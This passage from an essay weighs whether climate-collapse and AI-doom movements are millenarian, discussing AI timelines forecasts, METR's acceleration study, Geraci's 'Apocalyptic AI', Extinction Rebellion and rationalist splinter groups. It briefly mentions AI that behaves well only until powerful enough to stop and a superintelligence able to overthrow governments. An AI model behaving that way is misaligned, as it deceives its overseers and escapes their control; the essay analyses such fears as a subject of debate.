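Newspapers and magazines often missed all this. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, collects examples, including an *Inc* headline saying that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027". As with Thunberg, a date for one thing was reported as a date for the end. The organisation is right to object, although *AI 2027* does have the year in its title.

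In November 2020 Kokotajlo also put the chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50 per cent. He meant the point after which people could no longer change the outcome, which could come well before anyone was hurt.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a good deal in both directions. His median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he and Lifland define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, was around 2070 in 2018. It had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022 and risen to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was then advancing at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the spring the dates began to move earlier again.

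The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

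Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, on an index that combines many tests. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI doing the research. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of so much acceleration by that month had been less than 4 per cent.

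This is real evidence, but it has gaps and comes from one company. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard METR assumed the tests were, and METR described the 80 per cent as a guess. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the details behind that conclusion. Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the superhuman researcher between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Some of these rely on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they are not fully independent checks.

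Other researchers looking at the same year of progress disagree about what comes next. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI risk for many years, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for automating all work is 2040. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for keeping a wide range of dates in mind and thinks that AI capable of transforming the world is probably a decade away.

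Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date for the arrival of superintelligence. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book, separates "easy calls" from "hard calls" and puts the timing of superintelligence among the hard ones. They write that it might take another ten years, or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 could warn the American government about atomic weapons but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. They also note that the forecasting site Metaculus moved its estimate for general AI from 2049 to 2033 in two years.

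The comparison with Szilard is fair, though the passage of time can't disprove a warning that has no date. Soares does have a time frame in mind. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, and he has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. The acceleration at Anthropic may support that time frame today, but he stopped saving too long ago for it to have been his original reason.

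### Whether the end comes suddenly

Climate change mostly fails the second half of Cohn's test, because warming builds up over decades and the damage grows with it. But parts of the climate system could shift abruptly. Some scientists argue that warming beyond certain thresholds would set off a cascade of feedbacks and commit the planet to a state they call "Hothouse Earth". Skrimshire describes their view that what people do within a decade affects the odds of this happening. One such feedback, which Anderson mentioned in Chicago, is that thawing permafrost releases methane, which causes more warming.

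But a planet can be committed to a change long before the change is complete. The IPCC expects that even sustained warming of 2 to 3°C would take thousands of years to melt nearly all of Greenland's ice. Anderson's maps of a flooded Manhattan showed where the water might end up but gave no date. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that predictions of drowned coastal cities have failed to come true "on schedule", but this objection applies only to predictions that gave a date.

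Societies could break down faster than the climate does. The French collapsologists expect failures to spread between finance, energy and food, and a banking panic takes only days. They are closer than climate scientists to Cohn's sects in how suddenly they expect the end to come.

The case for a sudden change is more explicit with AI. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's systems at first let it do a week and a half's worth of research on algorithms in a week. Better systems raise that figure, which brings still better systems sooner. AI 2027 gives a hypothetical example in which human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain kind of model every year. If AI made them a hundred times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, though only for some weeks or months before returns diminished. The climb from research engineer to superhuman at everything takes a year in the scenario, but AI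 2027 says it could plausibly be five times faster or slower. That gives a range of about ten weeks to five years, and the change would not be very sudden at the slow end.

### What a near date is evidence of

In June 1991 volcanologists warned people living around Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines to leave, and within days it produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. The prophets at Münster had also urged people to move at once because destruction was weeks away. The volcanologists based their warning on earthquakes and gas measurements, while the prophets based theirs on revelations. We would expect a short horizon both from a false prophet and from someone who has noticed a real and near danger, so we can distinguish them by their reasons for the date but not by how soon it is.

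By this test the IPCC is not millenarian. Its 2030 figure is a target, most of the damage it describes grows gradually, and it gives no year for the end of civilisation or anything as large.

The climate collapse movement is split on whether the end is near. Extinction Rebellion has announced a near deadline more than a near end, though its slogans blur the two. Bendell and the collapsologists do expect the present order to break down quite soon, and perhaps quickly, so they meet the test for imminence. The evidence that the world is warming is very strong, but Bendell also needs to show that the damage of the next few years will be more than societies can survive, and the IPCC has made no such finding.

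AI risk researchers' forecasts range from Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year to Erdil's 2040, so the researchers can't be grouped together as expecting it "soon" or not. Many expect the change to be fast once it starts. These researchers think a technology may be near and that it carries a risk of catastrophe.

The AI doom movement's best-known writers meet both halves of the test, though they refuse to name a year. They now have better evidence for a short horizon than when they adopted it, but that evidence is only about when superintelligence might arrive. Whether it would then kill everyone depends on the separate argument about misaligned goals.

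## The redemptive narrative: what is expected after the catastrophe

Millenarians believe in a redemptive narrative, a story in which catastrophe, or escape from it, leads to a healed or perfected world. The Anabaptists at Münster, besieged and increasingly hungry, looked forward to an age with no princes and no weeping. Many people fear a disaster without expecting anything good to come of it, and a movement of such people is at most apocalyptic.

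A movement is millenarian only if its believers expect a new world far better than the present one. It isn't enough for them to think such a world is possible, or to expect one that is merely better than the catastrophe. Almost everyone who warns of a danger thinks life will go better if people avoid it, and the survivors of most disasters rebuild something, so hoping for either does not make a movement millenarian.

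### Earth First! and the golden age

The clearest environmental case is Earth First!, the American wilderness group. Dave Foreman and its other founders had mostly worked in conservation lobbying. They lost faith in the federal government around 1980, after its review of roadless forest land left most of that land open to development. In *Earth First!* (1995), Martha Lee concluded from interviews with members and from their newsletter that the group was millenarian. The five characteristics that Crockford lists come from Lee's work.

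Members expected an imminent apocalypse. One said that economic collapse was "only a heartbeat away" and could come the following week, though it might take longer. They welcomed the collapse because they expected it to end industrial capitalism, which was destroying more wilderness every day. They saw themselves as an elect who understood the value of wilderness and would save as much of it as they could before the crash.

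The group expected a golden age, the final stage of history, to follow the crash. In their statement of principles, the founders promised that people would be "happier, healthier, more secure, and more comfortable" in a society that lived in balance with nature. The philosophers whose ideas the group shared imagined small democratic communities with simple needs. In its first platform, the group called for forty-one wilderness areas covering over 137 million acres, about the area of France, and proposed demolishing the roads and towns already inside them.

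In 1987 the group's journal ran an article on how AIDS might benefit the environment by reducing the human population. According to Crockford, the article horrified newer members. Lee traces the wider quarrel to a disagreement about human nature. The newcomers, who cared about social justice as well as wilderness, thought that education could improve people, so a just society might follow the crash. Foreman and his allies had stopped believing this and gave up hope for any human community after the crash. Foreman left in 1990 and helped start a new journal, *Wild Earth*, while the newcomers kept the old name.

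Lee calls the newcomers millenarian and Foreman's side apocalyptic. Neither label fits perfectly. Foreman's side believed that all species have an equal right to exist, so they would still have considered a continent of recovering forest without people a good outcome. They also did not behave much like people waiting for the end. By 1995 Foreman sat on the board of the Sierra Club, a mainstream conservation organisation, and was planning a network of reserves across North America.

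Lee thinks a 1994 article in the newcomers' journal sums up their belief well. It proposed restarting the calendar at Year One and added that "maybe we'll be lucky enough to see the year" Two, which sounds at least partly like a joke. After 2000, some younger activists tried to combine the two outlooks, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Third Decade and Beyond*.

Earth First! is only indirect evidence about today's climate collapse movement. Its founders worried mainly about logging, dams and vanishing species, and the group had thousands of members at most. But it shows that a modern environmental group with no god can have the whole millenarian pattern, including the expectation of a golden age.

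### What the collapse writers hope for

The British writers Paul Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine drafted the manifesto of the Dark Mountain Project in the autumn of 2008, while banks were failing. They wanted writers and artists to stop telling stories about progress and about human separation from nature. Crockford reads Kingsnorth as suggesting that we would be better off not saving our society, because a more harmonious one would follow. That reading would put Kingsnorth close to the early Earth First! movement.

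The manifesto partly supports her. At the end of *The Dark Mountain Manifesto*, Kingsnorth and Hine promise a "hope beyond hope" and say they believe that "something enormous may be out there, waiting to meet us". The language is religious in tone, but they do not say what the enormous thing is, and they admit they are slightly nervous about it. The project's introduction, *Dark Mountain*, says only that the age of collapse "could also offer a new start" if people choose carefully. On his website Kingsnorth describes the future we are creating as "depleted", which does not suggest a golden age.

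Hine (2018), in *The Dark Mountain Project*, explains the hope more soberly. He borrows the writer John Michael Greer's distinction between a problem, such as a broken leg, which has a solution, and a predicament, such as old age, which people can only respond to well or badly. Hine thinks our situation is a predicament, and he sets out to explore the possibilities between keeping our present way of life and going extinct. The actions he recommends include preserving knowledge that might not survive the coming decades and mourning the species and languages already lost. This is closer to preparing for a long decline than to expecting the New Jerusalem.

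Jem Bendell's *Deep Adaptation* (2020), the revised edition of his paper, is more specific about both the horror and the hope. Bendell tells readers that in a collapse they would have no running water, would depend on neighbours for food, and "will fear being violently killed before starving to death." He does not think despair is simply bad, because people who lose a way of life or receive a terminal diagnosis sometimes come to see the world differently. He also discusses "radical hope", which means hope for a future good that people cannot yet picture. The phrase comes from a study of how some Native American chiefs faced life on the reservations.

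Some of the consolations Bendell has in mind are concrete and fairly modest. Synthetic Zero's *Deep Adaptation an Introduction* (2019) quotes his examples of "restoration", which include rewilding landscapes, eating with the seasons and rediscovering games that need no electricity. Bendell goes a little further in his endorsement of Read and Alexander's *This Civilisation Is Finished*, saying the book leaves you feeling that "something better might even be born". This hope is still tentative, even though endorsements tend to be enthusiastic.

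A critic in PESA Agora, a magazine about the philosophy of education, says Deep Adaptation feels like "a new opium of the people". Marx used the phrase for the comfort religion gives to people whose suffering is real. Deep Adaptation does offer comfort, through acceptance and company, but unlike the religion Marx had in mind, it offers no reward in another life. Nor has Bendell told people to stop trying, and in Scoop's *Debating The Pros And Cons Of Deep Adaptation* (2020) he still calls for bold cuts in carbon emissions.

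The collapsologists Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens call collapse the beginning of their generation's future and leave open what will follow it. Servigne also co-wrote a book on mutual aid, arguing that cooperation is as natural as competition. So they hope for a smaller, more local life in which neighbours help one another. They don't think collapse will bring this about by itself, which is why they want people to prepare. They later wrote a book with Gauthier Chapelle about the inner and spiritual side of living through collapse, which critics who consider them religious can cite as evidence.

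French critics have called collapsology a religion. In *The Fanaticism of the Apocalypse* (2011), the essayist Pascal Bruckner had already made a similar complaint about environmentalism in general, comparing the carbon footprint to original sin. The comparison is fair to some environmentalists, who talk about flying as if it were a sin. But Christians also believe in redemption, and a story with guilt and punishment but no redemption is not millenarian. Some collapsologists deliberately avoid hope. When the sociologist Karl Malmqvist studied a Swedish online network devoted to collapsology, a former member told him that the others called hope "hopium" and policed anyone who showed signs of it.

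The movement around Extinction Rebellion also has an end-time story at its most pessimistic edge, which scholars of religion have pieced together from activists' statements. The story is roughly that climate change is bringing the world to an end, people can do very little to stop it, and the fossil fuel lobby is to blame. In this story, people may still be able to save themselves, at least morally or spiritually, by coming together and resisting.

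There is some evidence of a redemptive narrative in climate activism. The A22 Network, which links groups such as Just Stop Oil, declares that the old world is dying and that activists' choices will decide "the fate of both this world and the next". This language resembles that of the pamphlets Bernt Rothmann wrote for the Anabaptists at Münster. But one Extinction Rebellion activist told the researcher Diana Stuart, "Personally, I have no hope," and Stuart's interviewees still saw no reason to stop protesting.

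The scholars assembled their story from the words of several groups, and they accept that activists do not necessarily tell it in that form. The redemption in it is mostly a clear conscience, which is much less than a perfected earth. It is also a minority view. In an international survey of climate activists, 27 per cent expected mass extinctions that would include humanity, while 49 per cent thought humanity still had a chance to survive, which also falls short of a golden age.

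### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The best evidence of a redemptive narrative about AI comes from people who were looking forward to the redemption. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robots, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

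Ancient apocalyptic writers felt alienated because evil forces made good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil instead feel alienated by the body, because its limits make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Everything a person knew is then lost, which Moravec calls the worst aspect of death.

Their remedy is to "upload" the mind by copying the pattern of a brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. They hold that a person is the pattern, not the flesh, so the copy would be the same person. It could have spare copies and would never have to die. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes a plan in which uploaded minds would first have robot bodies and later only virtual ones. They would even resurrect the dead by simulating them accurately enough.

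The new world is cyberspace, which would eventually spread across the universe. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, and in the last the universe "wakes up" as ordinary matter becomes intelligent.

Moravec and Kurzweil treat technology as a continuation of evolution, so in their accounts evolution guarantees the outcome, as God does in Revelation. They start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil extends this into a general "law of accelerating returns", under which progress of this kind keeps speeding up. On this view, machines must soon overtake us.

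The resemblance is close, and Kurzweil openly calls the work a "spiritual quest". The expected salvation is near, almost total, and open to everyone who uploads their mind. Geraci says the resemblance matters whether or not the predictions come true, because such books influence which research gets funded. He also compares the United States with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced robots, but people were less inclined to expect robots to end history. If he is right, the story depends on culture as well as technology.

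Geraci's argument depends on the optimism of Moravec and Kurzweil, who thought the transition was both inevitable and good. Moravec expected machines to support humans in a "comfortable tribalism", rather like the Garden of Eden, before everyone uploaded their minds. He wasn't worried about hostile machines, because "antisocial software would sell poorly" and companies would stop making it. Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, was less optimistic and foresaw a war over whether to build such machines.

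The AI doom movement rejects Moravec's reassurance. If developers cannot tell what goals a system has, customers could hardly tell either, and many might buy an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

### From paradise to extinction

Geraci's three elements mostly disappear when the prediction is extinction. A parent who fears that AI will kill her children need not feel alienated from her body or the world. She probably likes the world and wants it to continue. She predicts no new body, and no new world except one without people.

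Ruby Thelot's essay on the AI apocalypse for the Social Science Research Council nevertheless extends the pattern to "doomers". Drawing on Geraci, Thelot sets out six stages: a "soiled" present, prophecy, tribulation, existential risk, intervention and utopia. To fill all six, Thelot combines the beliefs of people who disagree, such as Kurzweil's prophecy that AI will free us from our mortal bodies and Yudkowsky's fear that a misaligned AI will end humanity. Thelot also writes that the cataclysm is necessary for paradise in both the Christian and the AI story, but Yudkowsky does not see human extinction as a step toward paradise.

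But Thelot is right that the two camps are related. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which originally aimed to bring about superintelligence sooner. He later concluded that a superintelligence would not be kind by default. Like Foreman, he still expected a great transformation but no longer expected it to go well.

He did not give up the hope entirely, since he still thinks a perfectly aligned superintelligence would create a permanent utopia. This makes the AI case harder than the climate one. People who worry about AI often say that an aligned AI could help humanity cure diseases, end poverty and settle other planets. Some add that extinction would be so bad because it would destroy a very long and very good future as well as everyone alive.

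In the better ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the leading company slows down in time and its AI stays under human control. By about 2030, there are cures for many diseases, poverty is disappearing and people are setting off to settle the solar system. This world is imperfect because a small committee controls the AI, but it is much better than ours.

The Anabaptists at Münster expected the catastrophe to lead to the kingdom. In *AI 2027*, catastrophe and the good future are alternative outcomes. A doctor might tell the parents of a child with meningitis that she could die tonight or, with treatment, live another eighty years. Mentioning the eighty years is not preaching redemption, because they are part of what the child stands to lose.

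This answers only part of the objection, since escape from catastrophe can also be redemptive. Eighty more years of ordinary life is a modest hope compared with a permanent utopia. The charge then depends on how confidently people expect utopia. Yudkowsky expects present methods to end in extinction, so he does not expect utopia soon. Another forecaster might think superintelligence will arrive by 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, and believe that almost all the other outcomes are wonderful. She would be far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky but much closer to being a millenarian.

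### Moynihan on apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has been a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes critics' view that extinction is the latest version of the apocalypse. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he recalls the argument of his 2020 book that the two are opposites. In his account, an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by giving the wicked what they deserve and showing the faithful that their suffering had a purpose. Extinction ends that order because the only creatures known to care about right and wrong disappear, while the rest of the universe continues.

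Most people who warn of extinction don't expect redemption to follow it. Münster's prophets expected to survive and enjoy their victory. If an AI killed everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, Yudkowsky would die along with the people who ignored him, and no one would be left to say that he had been right.

Moynihan's distinction between extinction and apocalypse depends on what a person values. He assumes that moral order disappears with humans. Foreman's side of Earth First! would have disagreed, since they thought other species mattered just as much. For them, human extinction might have righted a great wrong, so it could also be an apocalypse in Moynihan's sense.

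Moynihan gives a similar example. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that history was moving towards ever higher intelligence and accepted that this would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Some people who want to accelerate AI now talk similarly about machines replacing us, although Moynihan suspects that some of them mainly want attention. Anyone who thinks our replacements would be worth more than we are can see human extinction as the fulfilment of history. This belief is far more millenarian than fear of extinction, and the AI doom movement exists largely to oppose the outcome these people hope for.

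Moynihan still thinks that extinction is a distinct and modern idea, and that the risks from AI are real. But he now says that questions about the final fate of morality in the universe tempt people to stretch sensible ideas until they meet religious needs inherited from older traditions. He thinks he may have done this himself at the end of his book, where he wrote about the ultimate triumph of intellect over nature.

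He sees the same temptation in hopes for aligned AI. Some people seem to expect it to settle every disagreement and bring history to a final, perfect state, which he compares to the Christian millennium of happy stasis. He would rather aim for a world that is "survivable rather than solved", in which people go on changing their minds about what is good.

His admission weakens the distinction less than it might seem. The stretching he describes comes from what people add to the prediction, such as a cosmic purpose for humanity or a perfect end to history, and someone can fear extinction without adding either. But the admission does mean that a critic should ask what a particular writer hopes for, because the word "extinction" does not rule out a millenarian hope.

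### Who expects a better world

The IPCC has no redemptive narrative in which a new age follows the catastrophe. In its most hopeful scenarios, the planet is still warmer, but rapid emissions cuts limit the damage and bring cleaner air and fewer floods.

In the climate collapse movement, only the early Earth First!, which belongs to an older generation, clearly expected a golden age after the collapse. Extinction Rebellion mainly wants to prevent harm. Dark Mountain, Deep Adaptation and the collapsologists expect some good to survive or grow in the ruins, but they are vague about what it is and do not think it is assured. Their hopes are redemptive only in a weak sense and fall well short of Cohn's test of totality.

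AI risk researchers vary most in what they expect. Some think superintelligence will come soon and go very well. They look forward to a transformed world within their lifetimes, and critics are right that this resembles millenarianism. Many others expect a mixed result or treat the good future as one possibility among several, and they work on the risk because they are not sure the good future will happen.

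The AI doom movement is apocalyptic but mostly not millenarian, though critics call it millenarian more often than they do the AI optimists. Some of its leaders believe that an aligned superintelligence could one day create something like paradise, a belief with roots in the kind of optimism held by Moravec and Kurzweil. But they do not expect catastrophe to bring that paradise, and they do not think anyone now knows how to build such a system. In the meantime, PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for the present world to continue without a superintelligence.

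## The elect, their prophets and their enemies

Millenarians usually regard themselves as an elect, a group with a special part in the end times. The Anabaptists at Münster believed that their prophets knew what God was about to do, that rebaptism separated them from the godless, and that they would survive when the rest of the earth perished. A group can hold any one of these beliefs without the other two, so to show that a movement has an elect, a critic needs evidence that its members claim knowledge outsiders lack, set themselves apart from everyone else, and expect a special fate.

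Claiming to know something that most people don't does not by itself show that a group sees itself as an elect. In January 2020, when China had confirmed only a few dozen cases of a new coronavirus, epidemiologists in London calculated from a few infected travellers that Wuhan probably had more than a thousand. They knew something alarming that most people did not, but they published the calculation for anyone to check, and they were as vulnerable to the virus as their neighbours.

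Experts know things that other people don't. Their claims start to look like a sect's when outsiders can't check them, or when people supposedly have to change inwardly before the evidence makes sense. Every profession and football club also separates members from outsiders. Very few ordinary groups expect a special fate at the end of the world, so evidence of that belief should count most.

### Extinction Rebellion

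The best evidence about Extinction Rebellion comes from Seagrave (2023), an anthropologist who took part in the movement. *Protest in the Face of Catastrophe* draws on weekly meetings and interviews in York between August and October 2019, and on large protests in Manchester and London. Seagrave calls the activists doomsayers, people with "prophetic knowledge in an otherwise ignorant or evasive age" who predict a catastrophe in the hope of preventing it. The activists preferred to call themselves the Earth's "fire alarm".

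Most of what they claimed to know was published climate science. Some of them also believed that people have to grieve before they can really take the science in, an idea they got from the American writer Joanna Macy, who mixed Buddhism, ecology and systems theory. Seagrave took part in a five-hour workshop that used her methods. Fifteen people walked silently around a room, then stopped in pairs and looked each other in the eye while the leaders listed extinct species, murdered environmental activists and the loss of a safe future. Some cried. Later, Seagrave played a person living seven generations from now, and a partner apologised for leaving a wasteland.

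Extinction Rebellion came closest to claiming a truth that only the initiated can see in its talk of changing consciousness. At a rally in London, a speaker told the crowd that the seeds of the future lay in grief and that "this is what consciousness evolving looks like". But people from outside the movement led the workshop that Seagrave compares to group therapy, and the day ended with to-do lists. Seagrave found it hard to tell whether the workshop had changed anyone's consciousness.

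Little separated the movement's members from outsiders. It had no formal membership or elected leaders, and groups of six to twelve people planned their own protests. A speaker in Manchester called it "a movement of humanity". Members also disagreed about the science. One student told Seagrave that supporters of Jem Bendell's ideas "sensationalise the science" and that their despair was a privilege.

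A movement can invite anyone to join and still believe in an elect, as the Anabaptists did when they invited people to Münster. What believers expect to happen to those who decline is more important. Extinction Rebellion's activists expected those people to suffer the same fate as themselves. One of their pamphlets calls the coming breakdown an "unhallowed horror", and Seagrave concludes that the activists are not millenarians, because they see no promise of salvation in the disaster. A veteran campaigner whom Seagrave calls Luke had no hope for the human race and thought that only heat-loving bacteria would benefit.

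Joyce (2020), in *Responses to Apocalypse*, compares the movement with the early Christians. Seagrave summarises the likeness as a shared emphasis on "existential vulnerability", roughly an awareness of how easily everything could be lost. Joyce, who lectures at a Catholic college in Melbourne, does not mean the comparison as an accusation. According to Extinction Rebellion's *Christianity and Protest* (2019), he came to think that his years of trying to live like Christ would become irrelevant if future generations could not pursue a spiritual life. He rejects the view that the climate crisis is a sign of the End Times, arguing that if humans are causing it, they are defying God by destroying the world early.

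In comments the journal published, a reviewer of Joyce's article complained that the first submission contained no real data on the movement and cited almost nothing but websites. Joyce rewrote it but could not find accurate figures for the international membership. The comparison is therefore about ideas and doesn't show how many activists share the attitude. Feeling vulnerable also doesn't make a group an elect. The early Christians felt vulnerable, but they were an elect because they expected Christ to save them.

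*Social Media, Environmental Activism and Implicit Religion* (Gürlesin, 2024) draws on 5,165 posts that Extinction Rebellion's Dutch branch published on X, formerly Twitter, from 2020 to 2023. Gürlesin, who studies religion at Tilburg University, looks for "implicit religion", the British scholar Edward Bailey's term for secular commitments that work like religious ones. The study describes six themes: common beliefs, a purpose that transcends everyday life, devotion to the cause, a sense of community, a meaning for one's own life, and hope when the future is uncertain.

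Gürlesin took these themes from the theories of Bailey and the Dutch sociologist Meerten Ter Borg, and illustrated each with posts. A nurses' union could also provide examples of nearly all of them. Its members believe in patient care, give up wages when they strike, call themselves "we", find purpose in their work and feel hopeful after a good picket. One of the Dutch posts on hope reads, "What a hopeful protest, together with so many kind people."

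The theme of transcendent purposes is more distinctive, but it includes a post about people disturbing the harmony of nature, a view that a secular conservation group might share. The wider research project also counted explicit and implicit religious vocabulary in the posts of 44 environmental organisations. The most prominent terms include "biodiversity" and "CO2". The study can't show that Extinction Rebellion's posts are unusually religious, because its list of terms is so broad and it doesn't compare the posts with those of a union or political party.

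In its posts, the branch does set its activists apart to some extent, calling them "rebels" and celebrating their willingness to face arrest. But it also declares solidarity with Greenpeace and housing protesters. In the posts Gürlesin quotes, the branch promises the rebels no special fate and worries instead about future generations.

Some of Extinction Rebellion's religious flavour is deliberate. Overland's *The eschatology of climate change* quotes Gail Bradbrook, one of the movement's founders, as saying that "you have to use biblical language" to talk about a mass extinction. The silent performers in scarlet robes who led a mock funeral down Oxford Street in 2019 had made a similar choice, and it drew the attention they wanted.

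### The rationalist community

The AI doom movement grew largely out of the rationalist community, which formed in the mid-2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on thinking more clearly. The two only partly overlap. Some rationalists doubt that doom is likely, and campaigners now look for help well outside the community. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to warn the public about rogue AI.

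Their claim to knowledge is still larger than Extinction Rebellion's. Brennan discusses it in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article for the magazine Asterisk. Yudkowsky's early essays, in Brennan's reading, implicitly promise that readers who master the art of thinking better can solve all their problems and join a "small elite" that shapes the future of humanity. Brennan, a rationalist, says this is untrue, and that newcomers are disappointed to meet ordinary people with no "brain tricks" beyond those taught by Statistics 101 and a good therapy workbook.

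People who claim to be better at thinking have a reason to discount outsiders on every subject, whereas epidemiologists claim to be better only at epidemiology. Brennan credits rationalists with being right early about Covid and with being among the first to warn about AI, which is some evidence in their favour. But Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, points out that some people who reject mainstream experts don't reason well enough to replace them. They then "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

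Academic work on AI safety describes a fairly close circle with a clear boundary. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and says it has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. A talk on the same research at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, argued that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

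Other observers agree that the circle is rather closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) quotes the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who says that rationalists and effective altruists built a well-funded ecosystem to "spread, amplify and validate their ideology".

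Plenty of small academic fields have jargon and a few dominant figures, so these are weak evidence of a religion. They are better evidence that people in the field didn't form their views independently. If a hundred people have read the same essays and formed their views by talking to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right than if each had investigated separately. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a sensible remedy: researchers should publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge them.

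A reply to *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a post by a Christian who lives among rationalists, calls rejection of faith "an unofficial litmus test for full membership". This is only one person's view, but such a test would be strange for a religion and would set the rationalists apart from the Anabaptists.

### The splinter groups

The clearest examples of an elect come from small groups in and around the rationalist community. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, and talked to ten people linked to such groups. One such group was Leverage Research, which set out to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people. Many later decided the occult was real, and the organisation broke into factions that fought one another with rituals.

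Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took some of its ideas from a roleplaying game. Its leader supposedly understood those ideas best, which gave him much control. The best-known group is the Zizians, a loose set of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths.

These groups resemble the Münster Anabaptists much more closely. Some claimed insights that outsiders could not share. Brennan's interviewees described people who spoke mainly to fellow members and dismissed outsiders as unenlightened, ignorant or evil. The Zizians and Leverage's researchers felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived.

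Brennan calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional", and reports more mutual support and vegan-friendly barbecues than coercion. The residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also thought they were helping to save the world. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, became less depressed, and now gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

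Brennan thinks that rationalist groups stay healthy when they do things at which they can visibly fail, such as learning to program, and go wrong when they spend their days in long, tense conversations about one another's minds. But most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs did harm too, and were not just excuses for a bully. People who take strange ideas seriously and act on them can do harm if the ideas are wrong.

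One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Ten interviews are too few to settle whether that is true. Brennan was also writing about a close-knit community and interviewed former partners. This brought unusual honesty, but it is also a reason for caution about the favourable overall verdict. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, accepts that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, but also that the case is not wholly anomalous.

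Brennan advises rationalists to keep friends outside the community, check surprising arguments with someone outside the group, and distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, especially when they conclude that harm is permissible. Brennan also asks the community to stop treating the lives of people who can't work in AI safety as pointless.

Critics sometimes don't distinguish the fringe of a movement from the rest. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) combines the Zizians, coercive psychological workshops, Harry Potter fan fiction and AI safety researchers into a single story about the people behind the warnings. It is fair to criticize the workshops, but most people who worry about AI have never attended one, and the Zizians' beliefs don't show what those people believe.

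### An end that spares nobody

The faithful at Münster expected to survive the apocalypse, whereas human extinction would kill believers along with everyone else. The comparison to an elect therefore fails on what should be its most important point, the belief that the faithful will be spared.

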